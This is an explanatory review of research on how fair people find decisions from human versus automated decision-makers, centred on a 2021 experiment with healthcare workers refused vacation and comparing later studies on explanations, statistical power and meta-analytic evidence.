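# Perceived justice and explanations from human and automated decision-makers: the 2021 study by Schlicker, Langer and colleagues

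## What makes a decision feel just, and why ask this about machines?

Organizational justice is a field of psychology that studies how fair people find the decisions their workplaces make about them. In 2021, Nadine Schlicker, Markus Langer and four colleagues applied these questions to automated decisions in *What to expect from opening up ‘black boxes’?*. They brought together work on shift scheduling, on fairness between people and machines at work, and on explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems understandable to people. In their experiment, healthcare professionals imagined asking for vacation and being turned down by either a human or an automated system. The study tested whether the refusal seems more or less just depending on who or what decides, and whether an explanation helps.

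The decision-recipient is the person a decision affects, and the decision agent is the person or system that makes it. In a hospital, the agent could be a ward's planner or a scheduling program.

### The four facets of organizational justice

Being disappointed by a refusal is different from feeling unjustly treated. A nurse may accept a refusal she dislikes but resent another that barely affects her. Jason Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, points to hundreds of studies in which people's ratings of fairness differ from their ratings of how favourable or satisfying an outcome was. The fairness ratings also help to predict trust in management, commitment to the employer and misbehaviour at work.

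Psychologists took about thirty-five years to identify what she is judging. They began with the outcome. *Distributive justice* is how fair the outcome seems, in this case whether it seems right that she works that week while a colleague goes on vacation.

*Procedural justice* is how fair the process seems. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied legal disputes, argued in 1975 that people judge the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict, and that they find it fair when they can state their concerns to try to influence the result. Researchers call this voice. Gerald Leventhal added other rules in 1980, including consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias and a way to correct mistakes. For the nurse, voice means that she can say why she wants the week before the decision is made, and that her reason could change it. Consistency means that the rule that blocks her request would also block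 the same request from a colleague.

Automating a decision affects these two parts of procedural justice in opposite ways. A program applies its rule the same way every time, which should count in its favour, but it also tends to leave the nurse with nobody to talk to. Although software can ask for the nurse's reasons and a human planner can ignore them, everyday experience may well lead people to associate voice with humans and consistency with machines.

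The remaining facets concern how the nurse is told about the decision. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag noticed in 1986, while studying recruitment, that someone has to carry out a procedure and talk to the people it affects. Jerald Greenberg later split this encounter into two facets. *Informational justice* is how adequate, honest and timely the explanation seems, such as whether the nurse feels she learned the real reason early enough to change her plans. *Interpersonal justice* is how respectfully she feels treated. She can experience either one without the other, for example when a planner explains the decision fully but rudely.

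Colquitt tested the four-part division in 2001 with a new questionnaire. In two independent samples, four facets fitted the answers better than one, two or three, but the facets overlap heavily. In studies that use the questionnaire, ratings of distributive and procedural justice correlate in the 0.50s, and ratings of procedural and informational justice in the 0.60s. A correlation of 0.6 means two sets of ratings share about a third of their variance, so a nurse who finds the explanation poor will often rate the process lower too.

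The facets of justice are still worth distinguishing because they predict different outcomes. In Robert Folger and Mary Konovsky's 1989 survey of factory employees about their latest raise, distributive justice better predicted satisfaction with the pay, while procedural justice better predicted trust in the supervisor and commitment to the company. If vacation works like pay, a bad process for granting it would weaken hospital employees' trust and commitment as well as leave them unhappy that summer.

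Later researchers also asked whose fairness people are rating, the supervisor's or the organization's. In three studies that Colquitt reviews, fair treatment by a supervisor predicted voluntary extra effort better than fair treatment by the organization did, even when the effort benefited the organization as a whole. A scheduling program fits neither category well. Employees might see it as part of the hospital's rules or as a substitute for their supervisor, and it's not clear that the findings about supervisors apply to it.

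### Equality, equity and need

Calling an outcome fair requires a rule for sharing things out. Suppose two nurses, Maria and Jonas, want the same week off and the ward can spare only one. The ward has granted Maria one request this year and Jonas four. Jonas has covered ten shifts for sick colleagues, and Maria has covered two. Maria has a hospital appointment that week, and Jonas wants to go hiking.

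Under the *equality* norm, everyone gets the same amount. Maria is behind by one request to four, so she gets the week.

Under the *equity* norm, people get a share in proportion to what they contribute. J. Stacy Adams gave this its standard form in 1965: people compare their own ratio of outcomes to inputs with someone else's, and feel that things are equitable when

$$\frac{O_{\text{self}}}{I_{\text{self}}} = \frac{O_{\text{other}}}{I_{\text{other}}}$$

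If granted requests are the outcomes and covered shifts the inputs, Jonas's ratio is 4/10, or 0.4, and Maria's is 1/2, or 0.5. Jonas has received less for what he put in. Giving him the week raises his ratio to 5/10, equal to Maria's.

Under the *need* norm, the week goes to whoever needs it more. A hospital appointment outweighs a hike, so Maria wins again, regardless of her tally of past requests.

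A planner who explains the refusal also reveals which rule decided it, and the person refused may think that rule is wrong. If Maria learns that she lost because Jonas covered more shifts, she also learns that her appointment didn't count, and she may end up angrier than if she had heard no reason. Schlicker and colleagues included a contrast of this sort in their experiment, with one explanation that appealed to equality and another to equity.

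Colquitt defines distributive justice as the degree to which a decision follows the norm that suits its context, and reports that in organizations this norm is usually equity. Equality can seem fairer when the aim is group harmony, and need when the aim is personal welfare, a view that goes back to the psychologist Morton Deutsch. People on a hospital ward have reason to want all three norms at once.

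Much computer science instead treats fairness as a measurable property of a system's outputs. One such measure, demographic parity, requires that different groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. A program could pass this test by approving the same share of vacation requests from men and women, and still leave Maria convinced that it had wronged her. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair system has to satisfy both formal criteria and the people subject to its decisions. They find formal measures weakest on respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. Their framework is at an early stage and hasn't been tested. Because an audit of the outputs can't show how a refusal feels, researchers also have to ask the people who receive the decisions.

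### The hope behind opening black boxes

A black box is a system that turns input into decisions in a way the people concerned cannot see or understand. Some systems are too complex for anyone to follow, while others are opaque only to outsiders. The difference hardly matters to a nurse who enters a request and later sees a finished roster.

Explainable AI offers a remedy. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) describe how it should work in steps: a method produces information about the system, the information improves someone's understanding, and that understanding helps satisfy what the person wanted from the system. In the vacation case, the program reports that a colleague had fewer weekends off, the nurse sees why she lost, and she accepts the decision. Any step can fail. The stated reason may not be the one the program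 used, the nurse may not follow it, or she may understand it and still object to the rule.

Researchers had mostly assumed that the chain holds. Langer, Oster and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that presented explainable AI as indispensable for meeting such wishes. For the idea that it improves acceptance of systems, they list 27 sources that did not investigate it empirically and two that did. For fairness, they list 31 sources without empirical investigation and three with it.

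They also distinguish between what deployers want and what the people affected want. Deployers, who decide to bring a system into use, want acceptance above all, because a system that works well is a waste to them if everyone rejects it. The people affected want fairness and ethical treatment. Whether explanations will make people accept automated decisions is therefore a deployer's question, even when decision-recipients answer it. Whether a system is fair is also a separate matter from whether a person can tell that it is. Explanations help directly with the second, but a biased system stays biased until somebody changes it. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) repeats the warning five years later, and classes attempts to repair a system's biases through its explanations alone as misdirected effort.

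Developers want explanations to find errors and improve accuracy. Operators, such as a doctor who reads a system's recommendation, need to know when to rely on it and when to overrule it. Decision-recipients usually have no control over the system. Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* that they should get an explanation that lets them contest the decision, for instance by showing whether gender or race played a part in it. A chart of which variables changed a score may help a developer without giving a nurse affected by the decision any grounds to appeal it.

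For a long time, explanations of automated decisions served developers first. Interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single decisions, which helped them check models before release. Organizations seldom showed these explanations to end users. One explanation can't easily serve everyone. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the formality that regulators and auditors look for may clash with the simplicity that end users want.

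In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied what affected people ask about automated systems. They interviewed 24 people recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retirees live. Each participant considered whether to adopt one of two systems, a program that predicts job prospects or a health wristband for elderly care, and could question a researcher first. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it operated. The answers raised their confidence in their decisions, but many had trouble judging how well they had understood. The sample is small and nobody in it had just received a refusal, but the findings suggest that a worried person wants to know why an institution uses the system at all, which a technical account of one decision leaves out.

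### Two forerunners

Two earlier studies, which share authors with the 2021 experiment, had already examined organizational justice in relation to machines. In *The Importance of Procedural Justice in Human–Machine Interactions*, Ötting and Maier (2018) varied whether a human team leader, a humanoid robot or a computer system made a decision about employees, and whether the procedure was fair. Their paper reports two experiments, one on allocating new tasks (149 participants) and one on allocating places in vocational training (145 participants). They expected the procedure to matter most when a human decided, less with the robot and least with the computer.

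In both experiments, the fairness of the procedure affected attitudes and behaviour such as job satisfaction and willingness to do more than the job requires. The type of decision agent did not detectably change the size of that effect. Ötting and Maier conclude that people react to fair and unfair treatment by machines as they do to treatment by humans. This is a little strong for the evidence, because each experiment split its participants into six groups (two procedures by three agents) of about 25 people, and a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups that small. The experiments also fixed in advance which procedures were fair, so they leave open whether people see the same procedure as equally fair when a machine runs it.

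Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, started from the workers' own ideas of fairness, interviewing three nurses from different wards of one retirement home. All three wanted equality when asked in general terms but switched to need when discussing particular conflicts, and none appealed to equity. One said, for example, that a doctor's appointment should take priority over a visit to the hairdresser.

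The interviewers also asked what a fair scheduling process would look like and how much transparency matters. The nurses resented planners who assigned shifts without asking them. One said: "You cannot just decide over my head." They also wanted to know why a request had been turned down, and one expected less resentment if planners were open about the problems. But two of them did not want to justify their own requests in front of colleagues. This makes it harder to explain decisions, because a planner who tells Jonas that Maria's need was greater may have to reveal something about Maria's health.

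Three interviews can suggest a pattern but hardly establish one, so Uhde and colleagues followed them with a vignette experiment, a study in which people react to described situations that they imagine being in. Fifty-one healthcare workers first wrote down what fairness means in shift scheduling. Twenty-five answers referred to equality alone, 11 to need alone and 11 to both. Four fitted no category, and again nobody mentioned equity. Each participant then rated 18 out of a set of 36 conflicts, in which they and a co-worker wanted the same day off, each with an argument from need, equality or equity. The ratings of outcome and process together ran from 1 (unfair) to 7 (fair):

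| Argument | Average rating when it won | Average rating when it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equality | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Equity | 4.11 | 4.99 |

Participants rated decisions that followed need as fairest and decisions that overrode it as least fair. The columns are not independent, because equity arguments often lost to need arguments, which explains much of the high figure at the bottom right. Decisions in favor of equity still averaged slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants ranked equity last without judging it unfair. The examples may also have favored need, since a doctor's appointment or a friend's wedding is a strong reason for a day off. Whether participants themselves won or lost made no significant difference. This agrees with Colquitt's point that fairness is more than getting one's way, although the day off was imaginary and therefore easy to give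 up.

Uhde and colleagues also varied who settled the conflict. For some participants the system decided, and for others it asked the two co-workers to find a solution together. Participants rated the joint decisions as fairer, at 4.84 against 4.33, but the statistical support is borderline. The paper reports significance at the 5 per cent level, although its test statistic, F(1, 49) = 3.31, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. The larger problem is that people had a say only when the co-workers decided together, so the gap could reflect the loss of voice as much as any dislike of machines. Uhde and colleagues had deliberately left out a human planner who decides alone. Testing whether the machine itself makes a difference requires comparing it with a human who refuses the same request in the same way, as Schlicker and colleagues set out to do.

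## What did the 2021 experiment do and find?

Schlicker and colleagues presented the imagined vacation refusal to 209 healthcare professionals. It came from either a human or an automated system, with no explanation, an explanation that appealed to equality, or one that appealed to equity. Two agents and three explanations make six versions of the story:

| Decision agent | No explanation | Equality explanation | Equity explanation |
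|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Refusal only | Refusal with a reason about equal shares | Refusal with a reason about contributions |
| Automated system | Refusal only | Refusal with a reason about equal shares | Refusal with a reason about contributions |

Each participant in the online survey read one randomly assigned version. An even split would put about 35 people in each group. On the ward from the earlier example, an equality explanation might tell Jonas that he has already had four requests granted and his colleague only one. An equity explanation might tell Maria that her colleague has covered more shifts. These examples do not use the study's wording.

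Each participant saw only one version, which made it harder for them to guess what the researchers were testing. But this design compares different people, so it needs a larger sample. Schlicker and colleagues preregistered the study, recording their plans beforehand, so they had less room to present a chance pattern as a prediction.

This account of the experiment is based on two abstracts, one from the published article and one for a 2023 conference talk. They give the direction of each result but no averages, test statistics or effect sizes.

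### How the two agents compared

Participants rated interpersonal justice, meaning how respectfully they were treated, higher when the human refused them than when the program did. The program's lower score could mean that participants found it disrespectful, or that they thought respect was irrelevant. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) found both attitudes in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about automated decisions on loans, promotions and similar matters. One participant called a system "rude", while another found it hard to morally judge a computer that does what people tell it to do.

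Participants also saw humans as offering more voice and automated systems as deciding more consistently. But each participant had read about only one refusal, which can't show whether an agent treats similar requests alike, so the consistency ratings must largely reflect what people already believed about machines. The voice ratings probably do too, because if the stories differed only in the agent, the human planner gave nobody a better hearing than the program did. Staff at a hospital that replaces a planner with a program would then hold these expectations before the program made its first decision. A single survey can't show whether the expectations would last through a year of working with it.

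The wording of the questions may account for part of the difference in voice. Binns and colleagues tested a standard justice questionnaire on automated decisions and found some items hard to interpret, including whether people had been able to express their views and feelings during the procedure. They attributed this to the imaginary scenarios and to the fact that such questions presuppose a human decision-maker. Some people may give a program a low rating only because the question seems odd when it refers to a program.

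In their abstract, Schlicker and colleagues do not mention any difference between the human and automated agents in distributive justice, or any difference between the equality and equity explanations. Abstracts are short, so the omission is only weak evidence that the ratings were similar.

### Why did a missing explanation count only against the human?

The result that matters most for explainable AI concerns informational justice. Leaving out the explanation lowered the ratings for the human agent, and Schlicker and colleagues report no such drop for the automated one. Statisticians call this kind of pattern an *interaction*, because the effect of one factor (the explanation) depends on the level of another (the agent). With $H$ for the human's average rating and $M$ for the machine's, its size is

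$$(H_{\text{explanation}} - H_{\text{none}}) - (M_{\text{explanation}} - M_{\text{none}})$$

The first bracket is how much an explanation raises the human's rating, and the second is how much it raises the machine's. If the two were equal, the interaction would be zero, even if people rated the human higher both with and without an explanation.

The automated system's ratings were similar whether or not it gave a reason. They may have been high even without one, in which case the hospital loses little by leaving reasons out, or low even with one, in which case the explanation didn't help. The abstracts don't show which happened, so these are possible interpretations rather than findings of the study.

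People may expect reasons from humans but not from machines, so that only a silent human seems to be withholding something. This would fit ratings that stayed high. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), provides some evidence against it from two online experiments with about 200 US residents each. Participants read eight short cases about bail, half with a human and half with an AI program, and rated statements about the agent's responsibility from −3 to 3. The agents advised a judge in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants agreed most strongly with the statement that the agent should justify itself, for humans and programs alike. Human advisors scored slightly higher on it than AI advisors, by 0.167 points, and there was no significant difference between human and AI decision-makers.

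Bail is much more serious than a week's vacation, and Lima and colleagues' participants were onlookers. The word "expect" is also ambiguous. A nurse may believe that a scheduling program *ought* to give reasons and still predict that it won't, because programs rarely do. Lima and colleagues asked only what agents ought to do, so people may still be used to programs that give no reasons and not be offended by them.

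Participants may also not have recognized the machine's explanation as an explanation. A sentence from a human planner is clearly addressed to someone, but the same sentence on a screen may look like more output. If so, the ratings would have stayed low throughout. In early trials, Binns and colleagues noticed that people generally paid little separate attention to explanations until dialog boxes made them stand out. But all the decisions they studied were automated, so their results can't show whether people overlook a machine's reasons more often than a human's.

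The questionnaire may also be why explanations made little difference to ratings of the program. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), which concerns loan applications, participants judged whether the system "explains decision-making procedures thoroughly" and whether it tailors its communications to the applicant's needs. If Schlicker and colleagues asked similar questions, it is rather surprising that the ratings barely changed, since a program that gives no reason has clearly not explained anything thoroughly. Participants may have supplied the reason themselves ("it follows its rules"), or they may have settled near the middle of the scale because the questions did not seem to fit a machine.

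### Could the study have detected an effect for the machine?

All these readings assume that the difference between the agents is real. But an explanation could also have improved the machine's ratings somewhat without the study detecting it. Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction effect*, warn against the common mistake of concluding that two groups differ because an effect was found in one but not in the other. That conclusion needs a direct test of the interaction. Schlicker and colleagues may well have run one, but their abstract doesn't mention it.

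How large would an effect have to be for a study of this size to find it? The following calculation is new here and does not come from Schlicker and colleagues. It assumes 35 people in each of the six conditions and pools the two kinds of explanation. It measures differences in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's ratings spread, so the standard error of a difference between two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people is

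$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

and the smallest difference that the study can reliably detect is

$$d_{\min} = 2.8 \times SE$$

The statistician Andrew Gelman uses the factor 2.8 in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the usual target for statistical power, the true effect must be about 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero.

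| Comparison | People | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human against automated, overall | 105 against 105 | 0.138 | 0.39 |
| Explanation against none, within one agent | 70 against 35 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Difference between the two explanation effects | All 210 | 0.293 | 0.82 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The study was therefore reasonably able to detect overall differences between humans and machines, which makes its results on interpersonal justice, voice and consistency more reliable. It was much less able to detect whether explanations work differently for the two agents. That interaction is one noisy difference subtracted from another, so its standard error is about twice that of the overall comparison. Detecting an interaction of 0.41, half the size this study could reliably detect, would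 take four times as many people, or about 840.

Suppose that explanations raised informational justice by 0.6 for the human and by 0.3 for the machine, and that the sample reproduced these values exactly. The human effect would be significant, at 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the machine effect would not, at 1.4. A researcher could then report that a missing explanation lowers informational justice only for the human, even though explanations raised it for both. The difference between the effects, 0.3, would be about one standard error, which could easily arise by chance. These numbers are invented, but the abstracts don't rule out similar ones.

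The drop for the human also calls for caution, because it may be an overestimate. In a comparison of this size, only sample differences of about 0.41 or more are significant. If the true drop is smaller than that, any statistically significant drop in the sample would overestimate it.

So the lack of a detected effect for the machine does not show that there is none. Psychologists often make this mistake. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals. It estimates that 76% to 85% of articles that discuss a nonsignificant result treat it as a sign of no effect. Only 4% to 8% mention that the study may have missed a real effect.

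*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes, for biologists, several better ways to argue that an effect is absent. An equivalence test, for example, checks whether the data exclude every difference large enough to matter. That is hard to show with groups of 70 and 35 people. Even if average ratings of the machine had been identical with and without an explanation, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.41 to 0.41, which includes an effect that a hospital would care about.

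A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, used this method in a field experiment on how students see human and AI decisions. They collected data for four semesters, until the evidence was clear enough. They studied the decision-maker rather than explanations, but the same method would suit the null result that Schlicker and colleagues report.

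### Limits of the design

Participants in the 2021 study only imagined being refused a vacation. This let the researchers hold everything else constant, but it also removed the consequences of a real refusal, such as a missed trip or a quarrel at home. With so little else to react to, participants may have given more weight to who decided. Esch and colleagues studied real allocations of course topics to 329 students and found evidence against any difference between human and AI on all four facets of justice, while students' ratings depended heavily on whether they liked their topic. This doesn't overturn the 2021 results, because a course topic matters less than a summer vacation and few nurses would call a refusal favourable. But it suggests that the gap in ratings between human and automated decision-makers could shrink somewhat when people have a real outcome to be pleased or angry about.

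Every participant read about a refusal, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge an automated approval, and those judgments could well differ. In six experiments reported in *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024), people saw AI as fairer than a human when the decision went against them. Choi and Chao suggest that bad news makes people look more closely at who made the decision. Their finding is compatible with the human's higher ratings for interpersonal justice in the 2021 study, because people can see a program as both impartial and cold.

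Recruiting only healthcare professionals clearly helps because they know how a roster affects private life, but it also ties the results to one occupation with its own habits. Hospital staff usually know the colleague who got the week off and may have to work beside them the next day. A loan applicant never meets the people who got the money, and may care much more about the stated reason because they have nothing else to go on.

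The choice of explanations is harder to understand, because the 2021 experiment tested only equality and equity, although the healthcare workers studied by Uhde and colleagues had favoured need in concrete conflicts. An explanation based on need, such as "Your colleague has a hospital appointment", might have raised the machine's ratings more than either of the reasons participants received. It might also have raised them less, if people doubt that a program can weigh one person's circumstances against another's or dislike seeing a colleague's health used as a justification.

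Each participant saw only one version, which may also have hidden differences between the two explanations the study included. When Binns and colleagues gave 325 people either one style of explanation or none, the style rarely affected ratings of justice. When 65 other people saw four styles side by side, their ratings differed clearly between styles. A nurse who hears only that her colleague has covered more shifts has no reason to think about other rules the ward could have used.

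## Do explanations make automated decisions seem fairer in other experiments?

Two larger experiments have since found that explanations improve ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human decisions. Schlicker and colleagues reported nearly the reverse in 2021, finding that a missing explanation lowered ratings only for the human decision-maker.

### A refused daycare place

The *human–automation fairness gap* is the difference in how fair people find the same decision when a human makes it and when a machine does. Legal scholars care about this gap because people obey the law partly out of a belief that its procedures are just. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found such a gap between human and AI judges in two experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*.

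Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether giving reasons narrows the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions in public administration. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read three cases: an asylum seeker who wants to move to a reception center near his sister, a mother who wants a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate who applies for a master's program in psychology. Some participants saw decision letters signed by a human official, while the others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

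Each letter also gave one of five levels of reasons. With two kinds of decision-maker, this made ten groups of 408 to 436 people. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the outcome was and how fairly the applicant was treated, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows what the mother read in the daycare letter at each level. The numbers combine all three cases and come from the paper's statistical model.

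| Level of reasons | What the mother learns | Gain for the human | Gain for the machine | Human's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | She gets no place | – | – | 0.58 |
| Placebo | The office followed the "applicable regulations" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Abstract rule | Places depend on the capacity of the centers she chose, so that children are cared for near home from the date requested | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
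| Counterfactual | The rule, and that she could have had an offer if she had considered centers further away | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Causal | The rule, and that the centers she chose have no free place | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

A *causal* reason gives the factors that led to the decision, while a *counterfactual* reason describes what would have had to be different for another result. A *placebo* reason looks like an explanation but gives almost no information.

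Without reasons, the human's advantage was 0.577 points. Causal reasons raised the machine's rating by 0.391 points more than the human's, which leaves

$$0.577 - 0.391 = 0.186$$

About two thirds of the gap disappeared. The standard error of the 0.391 is 0.127, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.64. Henning and Langenbach tested this interaction directly. They also checked whether the human's ratings were already too close to the top of the scale to rise further, and found no sign of it.

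Even the placebo explanation, which only mentioned regulations, raised ratings for both the human and the machine, but it did not narrow the gap between them. It may have reassured people that the office did not act arbitrarily, but it did not address the mother's own case, and people may doubt that a machine considered her case at all. An individual reason shows that the decision at least used the details of her application. This would explain why individual reasons raised the machine's ratings more than the human's, but the experiment did not test this.

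Counterfactual and causal reasons did about equally well overall. This matters for complex systems because developers often can't say which inputs caused a result but can work out which changes would have altered it. In the daycare case, however, participants rated the causal letter as clearly fairer. The counterfactual letter may sound like a reproach, since it tells a mother who wanted daycare within walking distance that she should have looked further away.

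The results also varied between cases. In the case about a university place, individual reasons from a human did no better than the placebo. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the admission rule may have been too long, but they cannot be sure because the cases also differ in many other ways.

They also write that individual reasons effectively closed the gap in the university and refugee cases, where the remaining differences are not significant. This is convincing only for the university case. With causal reasons, the difference there was 0.06 points, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. In the refugee case, the difference was 0.18 points and the interval reaches about 0.4, so most of the original gap could remain.

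The decisions in this study were simple, with clear criteria and little room for discretion, and participants judged letters addressed to other people. The numbers come from the 2024 discussion paper. Henning and Langenbach revised it in 2025, with the same sample and main conclusions in the abstract. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2026.

German administrative law allows exceptions to the duty to give reasons when a decision is automated. If perceived fairness were the only concern, it would make more sense to exempt human decisions instead, because the lack of individual reasons lowered the machine's ratings more than the human's.

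### A rejected job application

The second experiment comes closer to the workplace. In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) asked 921 Austrians of working age to imagine that they had applied for a job as a senior marketing manager. In the scenario, the interview questions felt too personal, and the applicants were later rejected by email. Either a human recruiter or an AI-based conversational agent held the interview and chose the candidates. Half of the emails gave no reason, while the rest explained that the top candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and had worked in senior management and in the industry.

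Participants rated the outcome, the process and their interpersonal treatment from 1 to 5, along with whether they would recommend the company:

| Average rating | AI, no explanation | AI, explanation | Human, no explanation | Human, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome fairness | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Process fairness | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Interpersonal treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
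| Would recommend the company | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

The explanation raised ratings of interpersonal treatment by 0.52 points for the AI and by 0.20 for the human. The increase was significantly larger for the AI on both this rating and outcome fairness, which barely changed for the human. All the averages were well below the middle of the scale, so the explained rejections seemed less unfair, but not fair. The scenario may partly explain the low ratings, because participants were unlikely to rate a process with intrusive questions highly.

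Malin and colleagues had predicted that explanations would improve all four ratings more for the human decision-maker. They reject the prediction for the two significant interactions, but mistakenly count the other two as support for it. Neither of those is significant (p = 0.142 and 0.181), and both point in the opposite direction from the prediction.

Malin and colleagues also find it surprising that people felt treated relatively well by an AI that explained its decisions, and see a contradiction with the 2021 study, in which the human scored higher on interpersonal justice. The conflict is smaller than this suggests, because their own participants also rated their treatment by the human higher, by 0.37 points, when neither gave a reason. With an explanation, the difference shrank to 0.05. The abstracts of the 2021 study report the human's advantage, but not whether it was smaller among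 people who received an explanation.

### The gap across many studies

Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants, including the 2021 experiment. Overall, people reacted more negatively to algorithms than to humans. Moritz (2025), in the dissertation *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions*, gives the effect sizes for the same set of studies, as correlations between the type of decision-maker and people's ratings:

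| Rating | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness in general | −0.13 | −0.21 to −0.05 |
| Procedural justice | −0.14 | −0.20 to −0.07 |
| Interactional justice (informational and interpersonal together) | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.11 |
| Trust | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 |

A negative number means the algorithm did worse. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of −0.13 corresponds to a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations, and −0.21 to about 0.43, which are small to medium effects by the usual rule of thumb. The gap seems widest on interactional justice, although the confidence intervals overlap. There were too few studies of distributive justice to analyze it separately.

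Effects vary a lot around the average. For general fairness, Moritz estimates that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.16 within studies and 0.17 between them, or about 0.23 combined. If they follow a normal distribution around −0.13, nearly three in ten would favor the algorithm. So it isn't very surprising that some experiments find the opposite of the usual gap. In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations in Human vs. Automated Decision-Making* (2021), for example, 200 participants received the same thorough explanations of a high-stakes decision from a human or an automated system, and they rated the system as fairer. Because the explanations were thorough in both cases, this comparison can't show whether they caused the result.

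The variation depends partly on how much the algorithm decides. For ratings of the system itself, such as justice and trust, the correlation was −0.16 when the algorithm decided alone. When it supported a human, the correlation was −0.04, which is not significantly different from zero. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) similarly found that even minimal human review removed the gap for legal decisions.

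The meta-analysis found that people usually see automated decisions as less fair than human ones, but it did not test whether explanations change this gap. The evidence that explanations help to narrow it comes from individual experiments.

In an online experiment in Moritz's dissertation, 483 participants completed a series of tasks in a simulated selection process and then learned whether they had passed. More transparency about the decision raised trust only among those who were rejected. Trust is not the same as fairness, but the result suggests that explanations do little for people who get the outcome they want. Schlicker and colleagues, like Malin and colleagues, studied only refusals, so explanations may matter less across all of a system's decisions than for refusals alone.

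### Why do the results differ from the 2021 study?

The 2021 study had too few participants to reliably detect an interaction smaller than about 0.82 standard deviations. This figure pools its two kinds of explanation, which gives about 70 people with an explanation and 35 without for each agent. By the same calculation, the threshold is about 0.37 for Malin and colleagues' experiment, which had four groups of roughly 230, and about 0.27 for a comparison of two levels of reasons in Henning and Langenbach's experiment.

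The interactions in these larger studies were between about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, so the 2021 study would probably have missed an effect of this size. But it found nearly the opposite pattern, and chance alone doesn't explain that very well. Suppose explanations had the same effects in 2021 as they had on interpersonal treatment in Malin and colleagues' experiment, about 0.2 standard deviations for the human and 0.5 for the machine. With the explanations pooled in the same way, a study of the 2021 study's size would find a significant effect for the human and none for the machine only about one time in twenty, though this becomes more likely when researchers analyze several ratings.

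The 2021 result concerns informational justice, or how people judge the explanation they receive, which neither of the larger experiments measured. People could find a decision fairer because of an explanation and still think the explanation was poor, but it would be odd for an explanation to improve other ratings and not the one most directly about it. Henning and Langenbach also asked how understandable each decision was, and the answers correlated highly with the fairness ratings. This makes it less likely that ratings of fairness and informational justice vary independently, though a decision can be easy to understand even if its explanation is dishonest or incomplete.

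The questions in the 2021 study may still have been poorly suited to a machine, as discussed earlier, but asking whether a decision is fair makes sense whether a human or a machine made it.

Henning and Langenbach assigned the levels of reasons at random, and individual reasons clearly raised ratings more than the abstract rule did, for both decision-makers. The evidence that individual reasons also narrow the gap between the two decision-makers more than the rule does is weaker. Moving from the rule to a causal reason added about 0.74 points for the machine and 0.48 for the human, but the difference of 0.26 is only about two standard errors from zero. Individual letters were also longer and contained more information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of personal content from the effect of the amount of explanation.

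If the explanations in the 2021 study only stated a norm, they resembled the abstract rule, and we would expect a smaller effect. But the abstract rule still raised the machine's rating by almost half a point, so stating a norm alone should have helped somewhat. The reason given in Malin and colleagues' rejection email, that the job went to people with more experience, also resembles an appeal to equity, and that reason helped the AI.

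Whether people accept the norm behind an explanation may matter more. Most applicants expect employers to choose by experience, and few parents can dispute a rejection when a daycare center is full. The healthcare workers whom Uhde and colleagues studied, by contrast, ranked equity last. An explanation that appeals to the wrong norm could inform a nurse without making her any happier with the decision. This doesn't explain why the same reasons would have helped the human planner, unless people are more willing to accept a debatable rule from a person.

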